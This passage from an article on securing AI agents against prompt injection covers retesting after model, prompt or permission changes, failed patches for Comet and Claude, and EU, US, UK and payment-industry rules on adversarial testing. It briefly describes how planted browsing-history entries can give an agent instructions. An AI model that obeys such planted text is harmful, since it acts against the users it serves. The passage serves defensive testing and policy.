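The developer has to repeat the test whenever the model, its prompt or its permissions change. A new permission can create a new injection point as well as a new way to do harm. For example, once an agent can read the browsing history, anyone who can plant an entry there can give it instructions. The failed patches for Comet and Claude suggest also testing each repair with an attacker who knows what has changed and tries to reach the same goal by another route. For a small change to the prompt, it may be enough to rerun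 the static attack set and a short adaptive search. A new model or permission calls for the full pre-release test. Some changes happen outside the developer's control, such as a shop adding its own assistant, so the developer also needs to test on a regular schedule and have a way to switch off a permission for all users within hours.

### Law and official guidance

The law requires only parts of this. The EU's 2024 AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. That duty covers the model, but much of what Zenity exploited was access that the surrounding product allowed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, covers browsers and is due to require regular security tests from December 2027, when it will also forbid the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It isn't clear whether an agent's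 openness to injection counts as such a vulnerability, particularly if vendors describe it as intended behaviour. In the United States, the evaluation practices that federal agencies published in October 2026 are voluntary. CAISI offers research findings, including its advice that security tests must keep changing to match real attackers, but no binding rules. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in December 2025 to concentrate on reducing the impact of prompt injection because they may never be able to prevent it entirely, Tech Digest reported. The payment card industry's security standard is not a law, but it sets a stricter rule for the industry's own systems, requiring penetration tests on a regular schedule and after system changes.
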